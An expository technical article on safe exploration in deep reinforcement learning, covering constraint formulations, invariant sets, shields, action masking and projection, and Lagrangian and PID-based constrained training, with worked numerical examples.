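# Safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning and the architectures that evaluate or restrict an agent's actions

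## Reinforcement learning, exploration and the meaning of a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent what the agent learns, which lets it work from camera images or a robot's joint readings. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial when some trials can do damage. A robot arm that exceeds its torque limit once may never work again, and a program that chooses drug doses must not try a lethal one to find out that it is lethal. Researchers have therefore added parts to the standard agent. Some estimate how dangerous an action is, and others stop, replace or correct an action before it takes effect.

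### The agent and its learning loop

At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, a description of its situation such as positions and speeds. A function called the policy, $\pi$, picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a new state $s_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_t$, a single number. This is a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state and action.

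The agent tries to maximize the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. On that reading, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second looks about two seconds ahead. This matters for safety because harm far beyond that horizon barely affects the discounted return.

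A value function predicts the return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A network that learns such a prediction is a critic. Many deep methods pair a critic with an actor, which is the policy network, and run the two in a loop. The actor picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a next state, and the program computes the prediction error

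$$e_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If $e_t$ is positive, the outcome was better than the critic predicted. The program then raises the critic's estimate for $s_t$ and makes the actor more likely to choose $a_t$ there. If $e_t$ is negative, it does the opposite. The two networks depend on each other, and *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) points out that the actor also collects the data on which both train. A critic that estimates danger therefore learns only about states the actor has visited.

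Five algorithms turn up again and again in this literature:

- Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.
- DQN (deep Q-network) does the same with a neural network, a buffer of stored experience and a slowly changing copy of the network that supplies the targets.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an actor-critic method that clips each update, to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data.
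- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy that chooses at random among actions, and pays it a bonus for staying random.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy that gives one definite action per state, and adds noise to that action while it gathers data.

SAC and TD3 both keep two estimates of $Q$ and use the lower one when they value the next state, as *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. PPO is on-policy, which means it learns from actions that its current policy chose, so it needs new interaction after every round of updates. The other four are off-policy and can learn repeatedly from old experience, such as a crash, even if it came from a different policy or a human demonstrator.

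### Why exploration causes violations

An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks is best will not discover a better one, so every algorithm on the list includes some randomness. The simplest method is the ε-greedy rule, common in Q-learning and DQN. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Every action, however bad, therefore has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$ at every step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

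Suppose a robot is driving along the edge of a loading dock and has four possible moves, one of which sends it over. Even if its value estimates are already perfect, the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ picks the fatal move with probability 0.025 per step. Over 100 steps along the edge, the chance of a fall is $1 - 0.975^{100}$, or about 92%. A robot that starts out choosing uniformly at random has a 94% chance of falling within ten steps.

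Random exploration can also be dangerous when actions are continuous. The most rewarding torque is often close to the limit, and if the policy's preferred command is right at the limit, symmetric noise pushes half of the commands past it. Noisy estimates can also lead the agent to dangerous actions. Murphy describes how choosing the maximum of several such estimates favours actions that look good by accident, and an untried action is likely to be one of these. Some methods also add an exploration bonus for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely visited, which rewards it for entering situations that nobody has checked for harm. Designers usually shrink $\varepsilon$ or the noise over time, but that helps late in training, when the agent has already met most of the dangers.

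### What a penalty in the reward can and cannot do

The obvious remedy is to subtract something for harm. Let $c(s,a)$ be a cost, a signal separate from reward that records harm, and train an ordinary agent on

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a).$$

This needs no new algorithm, which is a real advantage. If training takes place in a simulator, it may be enough.

One difficulty is timing. The penalty reaches the agent only after the harmful step, so the agent has to fall off the dock before it can learn to stay away from the edge. A neural network may generalize from one fall to similar edges, and recorded accidents can stand in for new ones, but with neither records nor a model the first fall is the price of the lesson. (Any method that learns about harm purely from its own costs has this defect, whether it uses a penalty or a formal constraint.)

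The other difficulty is that sometimes no weight $\lambda$ singles out the best policy. Suppose a safe road earns 100, and a shortcut earns 110 but has a one-in-ten chance of a crash, which has a cost of 1. The agent always takes the shortcut if $\lambda$ is below 100 and never takes it if $\lambda$ is above 100. If the operator will accept a crash on 5% of trips, the best policy takes the shortcut half the time and earns 105 on average. Setting $\lambda = 100$ doesn't single out this policy, because every mixture of the two roads then scores the same.

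*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a similar jump in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran up massive constraint costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports a more gradual trade-off on simulated control tasks. Weights of 0.1 or less tended to bring more reward and more violation, and weights from 1 to 100 usually brought less of both, but no setting reliably satisfied the constraint. On one task, violations dropped quickly at first, then climbed again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the reward rose.

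*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that tasks with higher attainable reward need larger penalties. Reward also grows during training, so a penalty weight that suits the start is too small by the end. A weight large enough for the end may lead the agent to ignore the reward from the outset and do nothing useful. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) also notes that too large a weight can produce policies that are safe because they never reach the goal.

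Paternain and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently flexible policy, varying the penalty weights can reach the same trade-offs as specifying safety levels. This is the best argument that penalties can work in principle, but nobody knows which weight corresponds to which level of safety, and the operator generally knows only the level. This is a reason to write the safety requirement directly as a constraint. Lagrangian training, which adjusts $\lambda$ automatically until the constraint holds, grew out of this idea.

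### Three kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Three of them cover most of what a reader needs. In each, the agent maximizes expected return over policies that satisfy the constraint, and $T$ is the last step of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

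The most popular is a budget $d$ on expected cumulative cost. With $c_t$ as the cost of step $t$, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots + \gamma^T c_T\right] \le d.$$

A decision problem with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The budget applies to the average cost over episodes, so an agent with a budget of 25 complies even if it incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth. Limiting the average is reasonable for wear, fuel or mild discomfort, where the total matters, but poorly suited to collisions with pedestrians.

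A bound on the probability of violation limits how often an episode goes wrong at all:

$$\Pr_\pi\left(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le T\right) \le \delta.$$

Here $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of forbidden states. With $\delta = 0.01$, one episode in a hundred may contain a violation. The bound does not limit how bad that episode is, so a moment in the forbidden set counts the same as an hour. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) gives the example of spacecraft landing, where operators accept a small known risk of a crash.

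Whether the bound covers the whole episode or each step separately makes a large difference. Paternain and colleagues insist that it cover the whole episode. If each step carries an independent risk of 0.001, every step is 99.9% safe, but an episode of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of going wrong.

The strictest of the three is a condition that must hold at every step:

$$\Pr_\pi\left(c(s_t,a_t) \le \bar c\,\right) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

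where $\bar c$ is the highest cost that a single step may have. It permits no violations, rare or otherwise, and a clean record so far earns the agent no credit. Kushwaha and colleagues list torque limits, minimum distances between vehicles and maximum doses as cases that call for it. The agent usually pays in reward, because it must give up every action that might break the limit, including those that almost never would.

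The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of $\delta$ on that number guarantees a failure probability of at most $\delta$. This is useful because standard algorithms can optimize an expected sum but can't directly optimize the probability. But the budget can be far too strict. A walking robot that falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the ground for 50 steps has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected number of unsafe steps of 0.5, so a budget of 0.01 would rule it out.

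Discounting introduces an error in the other direction. A common method sets the cost to 1 on entry into a failure state and 0 otherwise, and treats the expected discounted sum as the probability of failure. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to that sum, so a policy that crashes at step 500 in every episode would pass a threshold of 0.01. Paternain and colleagues account for this by limiting their guarantee for the discounted problem to the period before a chosen time, and tightening the constraint as that time gets later.

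A budget that every episode must respect falls between a budget that must hold only on average and a condition that must hold at every step. Wachi and colleagues show that this per-episode budget is equivalent to an every-step condition. The agent tracks how much of its budget remains, and the cost of each step may not exceed that amount.

### Safe in the end, or safe throughout

All three formulas constrain a single policy $\pi$, but training produces a long series of policies, most of them bad. A method may produce a final policy that satisfies its constraint perfectly after thousands of crashes during training. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of the field as satisfying constraints "during training and deployment", but many methods are designed to satisfy them only during deployment.

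Wachi and colleagues record whether each method they survey has a theoretical guarantee of safety after convergence, during training, or both. In their table, one of the 18 methods that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget has a guarantee for training, compared with seven of the eight built on the every-step condition with a fixed limit. One can check an every-step condition before acting but can only estimate an expected cost from many episodes, which helps explain the difference. These guarantees rest on assumptions about the environment, and a method without a guarantee may still behave well in practice.

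The importance of safety during training depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, a crash only wastes computing time. Training on a fixed set of recorded data avoids the danger during training, because the agent takes no actions until training ends. Both approaches postpone the risk to deployment, where the policy may meet situations that the simulator modelled incorrectly or the data didn't cover. An agent that must learn on the physical machine faces the risk during training. It also explores by adding noise to its actions throughout training. Engineers often switch this noise off at deployment, so the same network can be unsafe while it learns but safe in use.

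### Actions that are safe now and fatal later

Suppose an agent could check, before each action, whether the very next state is forbidden. That would still not keep it safe.

A car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the wall, the agent holds its speed for one more 0.1-second step. The car is now 38 metres away and has touched nothing, but a collision is certain. Even with full braking, it hits the wall about three seconds later at roughly 4.5 metres per second. A check that looks only one step ahead would have approved about thirty of those braking steps before detecting the collision, too late for any action to prevent it.

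The state "38 metres away at 20 metres per second" is not itself a violation, but it belongs with the dangerous ones. What the agent needs is a set of states from which it can always remain safe. Control theorists call a set $C$ of permitted states invariant (more exactly, controlled invariant) if for every state in $C$ there is at least one action that is certain to lead to another state in $C$. For the car, $C$ contains every combination of speed and distance at which the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. The safe action set then follows:

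$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : s' \in C \text{ for every possible next state } s' \,\}.$$

An agent that starts in $C$ and always chooses from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ never leaves $C$, and it always has a permitted action because the definition of $C$ guarantees one at every state in $C$. Checking each action before it is taken is therefore enough to satisfy a requirement about the entire future.

When the states are few and the dynamics known, a program can compute the largest such set by elimination. It starts with all states that are not forbidden, removes each state from which no action is sure to keep the agent inside the set, and repeats until no more can be removed. A designer can also settle for a smaller invariant set, such as the states from which a particular braking routine is known to work. This gives the same guarantee but also rules out some harmless actions.

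An agent can stay safe forever and still be unable to recover. A planetary rover that rolls gently into a crater breaks nothing, then or later, but it may never get out to explore further. Standard reinforcement learning theory rules this out by assuming that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Wachi and colleagues credit Moldovan and Abbeel, in work from 2012, with dropping that assumption and requiring instead that the agent always be able to return to its safe starting state.

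The definition of $A_{\text{safe}}$ is hard to apply in practice because it covers every possible next state, however improbable. If a gust of wind can have any strength, there may be no state from which safety is certain, in which case $C$ is empty. Designers then have to assume a maximum gust or accept a bound on the probability of failure. Even when disturbances are bounded, applying the definition requires knowing where each action can lead, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't know at first. Either a person supplies a model of the environment, or the agent learns to estimate the danger from experience, which requires getting close to some of it.

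## How the methods are classified, and three ways to change an unsafe action

Designers can build knowledge of danger, whether from a model or from experience, into the objective, so that the agent gradually learns to avoid harm, or into a safeguard, a component between the policy and the environment that immediately stops a dangerous action. Surveys have classified the methods by this choice, by the form of the constraint, and by the strength of the guarantee. These schemes group the methods differently, and surveys sometimes classify the same method in conflicting ways.

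### Changed objectives and changed exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) separates methods that change what the agent optimizes from methods that change how it explores. Later surveys still start from this division.

The changed objectives include the worst possible return, a weighted mix of return and risk, and return under a constraint such as a cost budget. García and Fernández use an example from Heger (1994) to show how much the choice of objective can matter. Policy $\pi$ has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and policy $\mu$ has $310 + 2\gamma$, so an agent that maximizes expected return chooses $\pi$. But $\pi$ sometimes earns only $44 + 2\gamma$, while $\mu$ never earns less than its average. An agent that maximizes the worst-case return therefore chooses $\mu$, giving up one point of average return to avoid the bad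 outcome. Such an agent can also become far too cautious, as Gaskett found in 2003 in tests near a simulated cliff.

The other methods leave the objective unchanged. Some use outside knowledge to keep the agent away from danger. For instance, the winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with networks that copied error-free teachers. Others let a teacher give advice during training, or use a measure of risk to decide how often the agent tries each action. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller. In some methods it steps in without being asked, which makes it close to a safeguard.

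García and Fernández admit that the two categories overlap, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. By convention, they classify a method under changed objectives if risk appears in its objective. The bigger problem today is that the division is too coarse. It puts Lagrangian training in one category and groups shields, masks, filters and recovery policies together in the other.

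### Sorting by constraint and by guarantee

Wachi and colleagues classify methods by the mathematical form of the constraint. Of their seven forms, one bounds the chance of a violation during an episode. The other six fall into two groups, limits on an expected value and limits that must hold with probability 1. In each group, a limit on the cost of every step can express the other forms if the limit is allowed to change from step to step.

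Sorting methods by constraint helps a designer find algorithms that suit a given requirement, but it shows little about how those algorithms work. For example, under the every-step condition with a fixed limit, Wachi and colleagues list two methods that have little else in common. The method of Turchetta and colleagues (2016) gradually extends a region known to be safe, while the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018) corrects each action the policy outputs.

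*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by the strength of their safety guarantee. With soft constraints, safety is only part of the training objective, so the agent may still try any action, especially early in training. These methods need no model and suit problems where unsafe actions do little damage. Methods with probabilistic guarantees restrict actions according to an estimated chance of harm, but still allow some unsafe ones. They suit problems where nobody can firmly bound measurement errors, model errors or disturbances.

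A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs in training or deployment, provided the stated model assumptions hold. The model can be much simpler than the real system, but it must cover everything the real system might do that affects safety. Krasowski and colleagues began with 620 search results and found 47 papers that met this demanding standard.

The boundary between the levels is not always clear. Krasowski and colleagues class Dalal's safety layer as probabilistic, while Wachi and colleagues credit it with a safety guarantee both during training and after convergence. They also disagree about Recovery RL, in which a learned safety critic estimates the chance of a future violation and a recovery policy takes over when the risk is too high. Krasowski and colleagues class it as probabilistic, while Wachi and colleagues record no guarantee for it.

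The word "probabilistic" makes these methods harder to classify because it can describe either the safety requirement or the evidence that a method meets it. A learned critic gives an uncertain estimate of danger. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) instead gives a formal guarantee that the agent stays within its limit on the probability of failure in both training and testing. The designer must already know the parts of the environment's dynamics that affect safety. Grouping this method with a network that has only learned to recognize crashes would be misleading, because the network provides no such guarantee.

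### Where the safeguard sits

A shield is a safeguard computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety specification. Researchers often classify shields by whether they act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, calls these pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

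The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is largely a matter of engineering. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and such versions of PPO and DQN exist. A post-shield is easier to attach because it overwrites the action, but the reward may then no longer correspond to the action the agent chose. The safety calculation is the same for both. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) explains that each follows from a single strategy that permits every action compatible with staying safe. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state of a model, then passes the result to the agent as a yes-or-no mask.

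When a safeguard corrects actions after the agent chooses them, designers must also decide how the learning algorithm treats the correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes treating the safeguard as part of the environment from treating it as part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the algorithm learns from the action it proposed and the resulting reward, even when the safeguard executed a different action. If it is part of the policy, the corrected action counts as the policy's output, and the program calculates how a small change in the proposed action would have changed the correction. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both cases, although training can go quite differently.

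*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) sorts methods by how they use a barrier function, which is positive inside a safe region and falls to zero at its edge. A controller that limits how fast the function falls keeps the system inside the region. The barrier can shape the reward, filter actions at execution time, or act as a constraint while the policy trains, so the same barrier can appear in a method with a hard guarantee and in one that still allows accidents early in training. For environments that change while the agent learns, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods For Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) sorts methods by how their safety mechanism adapts.

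### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues further divide the methods with hard guarantees by how they keep unsafe actions from reaching the environment. All of these methods use a check $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if a program has verified that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The check must never approve an unsafe action but may reject a safe one, so the set of verified actions can be smaller than the true set of safe actions.

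Action replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The replacement rule $\psi$ usually either takes a known safe action, such as braking, from a failsafe controller or picks a verified action at random. The failsafe version needs only one safe action per state, which helps when there is no time to compute the whole verified set.

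Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1.$$

This requires a meaningful distance between actions. Torques have one, but "turn left" and "open the gripper" may not.

Action masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions in the first place. With a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest:

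$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose a policy gives four moves the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the most likely move is fatal. The mask removes that move and raises the other probabilities to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

A mask guarantees safety only if someone has verified that the actions it allows are safe. Game-playing agents often use masks just to save time, for example by removing attack moves when no opponent is within reach.

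### One unsafe action, corrected in different ways

A robot stands at position $x = 9.4$ on a line, and there is a drop beyond $x = 10$. Its next position is $x + a + w$, where the action $a$ lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance $w$ is at most 0.1 in size. In the worst case the disturbance pushes the robot 0.1 toward the drop, so an action is safe if $9.4 + a + 0.1 \le 10$, or $a \le 0.5$. Looking one step ahead is enough because the robot has no momentum. From any position up to 10, it can step back by 1 and stay safe whatever the disturbance.

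The policy proposes 0.9, which would send the robot over the edge under every possible disturbance. A failsafe controller that always retreats executes −1 instead. Sampling may replace it with any value from −1 to 0.5. Projection gives 0.5, the safe value closest to 0.9.

Masking is harder to apply to a continuous range, because there is no list from which to strike the unsafe actions. One solution is to squeeze the whole range $[-1, 1]$ evenly onto the safe range $[-1, 0.5]$:

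$$\tilde a = -1 + (0.9 + 1)\cdot\frac{1.5}{2} = 0.425.$$

Krasowski and colleagues proposed this rescaling only for ranges with the same centre. Here the centres are 0 and −0.25, so the designer would first have to shrink the safe range to $[-0.5, 0.5]$. That would change the proposed action to 0.45 and rule out the longest and safest retreats.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed this restriction with three masks that work for more general safe sets. Their generator mask treats the policy's output as a set of coordinates inside the safe set, and in this example it gives 0.425 again. Their ray mask pulls each action toward the centre of the safe set, in proportion to the room available in that direction:

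$$-0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1.25}\,(0.9 + 0.25) = 0.44.$$

The distributional mask cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution above 0.5 and scales up the rest, so the policy never draws 0.9.

If an exploring policy draws its action uniformly from 0 to 1 in this position, half of its proposed actions are unsafe.

| Method | Executed in place of 0.9 | Executed actions overall | Average action |
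|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.9 | Even from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Failsafe replacement | −1 | Half exactly −1, half even from 0 to 0.5 | −0.375 |
| Sampled replacement | Any value from −1 to 0.5 | One third below 0, two thirds from 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.5 | Half exactly 0.5, half even from 0 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Linear rescaling | 0.425 | Even from −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Distributional mask | 0.9 never occurs | Even from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

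All five safeguards keep the robot safe, yet the average action ranges from a clear retreat to a clear advance. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. Projection makes the agent try the boundary of the safe set far more often than the interior, and a failsafe controller does the same for the failsafe action. Random sampling adds an equal amount of probability to every safe action, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the agent to use what it has learned. (In their training experiments, sampled replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking.)

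Rescaling keeps the shape of the policy's exploration, but unlike replacement and projection, it also changes actions that were already safe. For example, a proposed action of 0, which means standing still, becomes a step back of 0.25.

The correction also affects what the robot can do next. After projection, it is between 9.8 and 10. At 9.8 it can advance by at most 0.1, and at 10 it has to retreat by at least 0.1. After the failsafe retreat, it is between 8.3 and 8.5, where every action is safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projecting a few unsafe proposals in a row to the boundary quickly left the agent with a very small set of safe actions.

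With projection, the agent also can't learn from the reward how far its proposal was outside the safe range, because proposals of 0.6 and 1 both become 0.5 and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

### Methods that cross the categories

Many working systems combine these corrections. Krasowski and colleagues classify the 2018 shield of Alshiekh and colleagues as replacement, but its agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the list contains every action, the result is the same as masking the unsafe actions and taking the agent's highest-ranked action from the rest. Krasowski and colleagues also classify a method by Shao and colleagues (2021) as replacement. It samples new actions near the rejected one and executes the closest that passes the check, which makes it a rough form of projection, with a failsafe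 action for when no sample passes.

Even the distinction between intervening before and after the policy chooses an action can disappear. Suppose a safeguard rejects 0.9 and resamples from the policy until it draws a safe action. The executed actions then have exactly the same distribution as under the distributional mask.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines parts of several families of methods. A learned safety critic evaluates the proposed action. If the critic rejects it, the program takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for a nearby action that the critic accepts. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. The search resembles projection, and the fallback resembles Recovery RL. But the critic's output is a learned estimate, so projection does not by itself provide a hard guarantee of safety.

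Checking whether an action is safe and correcting it are separate design choices. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) allows different corrections with the same safety check. When the set of actions is finite, the shield can use the agent's value estimates to choose among the safe ones. When actions are continuous, it can project the agent's action onto the set of safe actions. The table below lists the safety check and the correction separately. It gives the strongest guarantee that each family typically offers, which holds only if the designer's prior knowledge is correct.

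| Family | What judges the action | What happens to a rejected action | What the designer needs beforehand | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | Nothing judges single actions; a cost critic estimates the policy's long-run cost | No action is rejected; costs change later behaviour | A cost signal and a budget | Soft; some algorithms have proofs for the final policy |
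| Dual-network designs | A second network that estimates danger | Its score falls, or the agent chooses another action | Costs or examples of harm to train on | Usually soft |
| Safety critics with recovery policies | A learned estimate of the chance of a future violation | The policy draws again, or a recovery policy takes over | Experience that includes violations, and a risk threshold | Depends on the critic's accuracy; often no proof |
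| Shields that act after the choice | A check computed from a model and a formal specification | The shield replaces it with a safe action | A model of the dynamics that matter for safety | Hard with a worst-case model; a bound on risk with a probabilistic one |
| Action masks | A set of safe actions, ideally verified | The policy cannot choose it | The safe set in each state, and an algorithm that accepts a mask | As strong as the verification of the set |
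| Projection filters | Constraints on the action, often from a barrier function or a predictive controller | The filter moves it to the nearest safe action | A model with bounded errors, and a distance between actions | Hard if a safe action always exists and the filter finds it |
| Outward exploration from a safe region | A statistical model with margins for uncertainty | The agent stays within the region it has certified so far | A safe starting region, and assumptions about how danger varies nearby | Usually safe with high probability |

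## Constrained training, in which costs shape the policy but no action is blocked

Constrained training gives the agent a cost budget and leaves it free to take any action. If an action turns out badly, a later update makes it less likely. Most other safety methods are compared with this one. It usually solves a CMDP. The standard approach combines the expected return $J_R(\pi)$, the expected cumulative cost $J_C(\pi)$ and the budget $d$ in one expression, the Lagrangian:

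$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. It plays the same role as the penalty weight in $r - \lambda c$, but training adjusts it, so nobody has to choose it. Training changes the policy to increase $L$ and changes $\lambda$ to decrease $L$. When cost is over budget, a higher $\lambda$ lowers $L$, so $\lambda$ rises. When cost is under budget, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

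### One update, with two critics

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a version built on PPO. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The program records the reward and cost of every step and averages the total cost per episode, $\hat J_C$.
2. The program fits a reward critic $V$ and a cost critic $V_C$. The cost critic learns from the same kind of prediction error as the reward critic, with cost in place of reward: $c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)$.
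3. The program changes the policy's weights in the direction $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left(\nabla J_R - \lambda \nabla J_C\right)$, where $\nabla$ marks the direction that raises a quantity fastest.
4. The program sets $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + K(\hat J_C - d)\right)$, where $K$ controls how fast the price moves.

(Stooke and colleagues do step 4 right after step 1, but the steps repeat in a loop anyway.)

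A single critic could learn $r - \lambda c$ directly, as in some earlier methods, but its estimates go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. Separate estimates of reward and cost can be recombined for any $\lambda$. The factor $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$ prevents huge updates when $\lambda$ is large. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem with a simulated car. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.0003 worked better at $\lambda = 5$, so the paper's method lowers the rate as $\lambda$ rises.

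The off-policy version, SAC-Lagrangian, also has a reward critic and a cost critic, but it trains them on stored experience. It can also adjust $\lambda$ using the cost critic's estimate instead of the measured cost. This needs less new interaction, but if the estimate is wrong, $\lambda$ can be set too high or too low.

### What a budget of 25 allows

Policy A has a return of 10 and a cost of 40. Policy B has a return of 7 and a cost of 20. With a budget of 25, A is 15 over and B is 5 under, so

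$$L(A,\lambda) = 10 - 15\lambda, \qquad L(B,\lambda) = 7 + 5\lambda.$$

The two are equal at $\lambda = 0.15$. Below that price the agent prefers A, and above it the agent prefers B.

The agent can get a higher return than B alone and stay within the budget by mixing the two policies. If it runs A in a quarter of its episodes and B in the rest, its expected cost is $0.25 \times 40 + 0.75 \times 20 = 25$, exactly the budget, and its expected return is 7.75. At $\lambda = 0.15$, $L$ is also 7.75 for both policies. Paternain and colleagues' proof that penalty weights can reach the same trade-offs as constraints relies on this equality between $L$ and the best permitted return.

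The mixed policy satisfies the constraint, yet one episode in four costs 40. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case. An agent has two steps, and on each it can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for neither. The budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and costs 2, which exceeds the budget by only 0.05.

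### Why the price oscillates

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 with $K = 0.001$, and the agent can switch between A and B instantly. Each update under A raises $\lambda$ by 0.015, so $\lambda$ takes ten updates to reach 0.15, and the agent exceeds the cost limit in all ten. After that, each update under B lowers $\lambda$ by 0.005, so the agent settles into a cycle of one update under A and three under B. The average cost over the cycle is 25, although neither policy has a cost of 25.

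A neural network changes gradually, which makes matters worse. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the agent runs A, so that return is $7 + 3p$ and cost is $20 + 20p$. For small updates, with $\eta$ as the policy's learning rate, the two quantities change at the rates

$$\dot p = \eta\,(3 - 20\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = K\,(20p - 5).$$

The right values are $p = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.15$. But when $p$ rises past 0.25, $\lambda$ may still be below 0.15, so $p$ keeps rising. By the time $\lambda$ reaches 0.15, $p$ is too high, so $\lambda$ overshoots as well. Both oscillate around these values without settling, like a pendulum without friction. Real problems usually have some damping, but Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, with $\lambda$ lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

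In control engineering terms, the usual rule for $\lambda$ is integral control: it adds up past errors. Stooke and colleagues add the two other parts of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the budget, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. In the example, with $K_P = 0.01$, an excess of 15 immediately gives a Lagrange multiplier of 0.15, which took ten updates under the old rule. The proportional term also damps the oscillations. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit.

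Proportional control damped the oscillations across several simulated tasks. A large $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the Lagrange multiplier then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. However, *Responsive Safety* may overstate the gain for people who tune carefully, because *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. Much of the benefit may be that $K_I$ becomes easier to choose.

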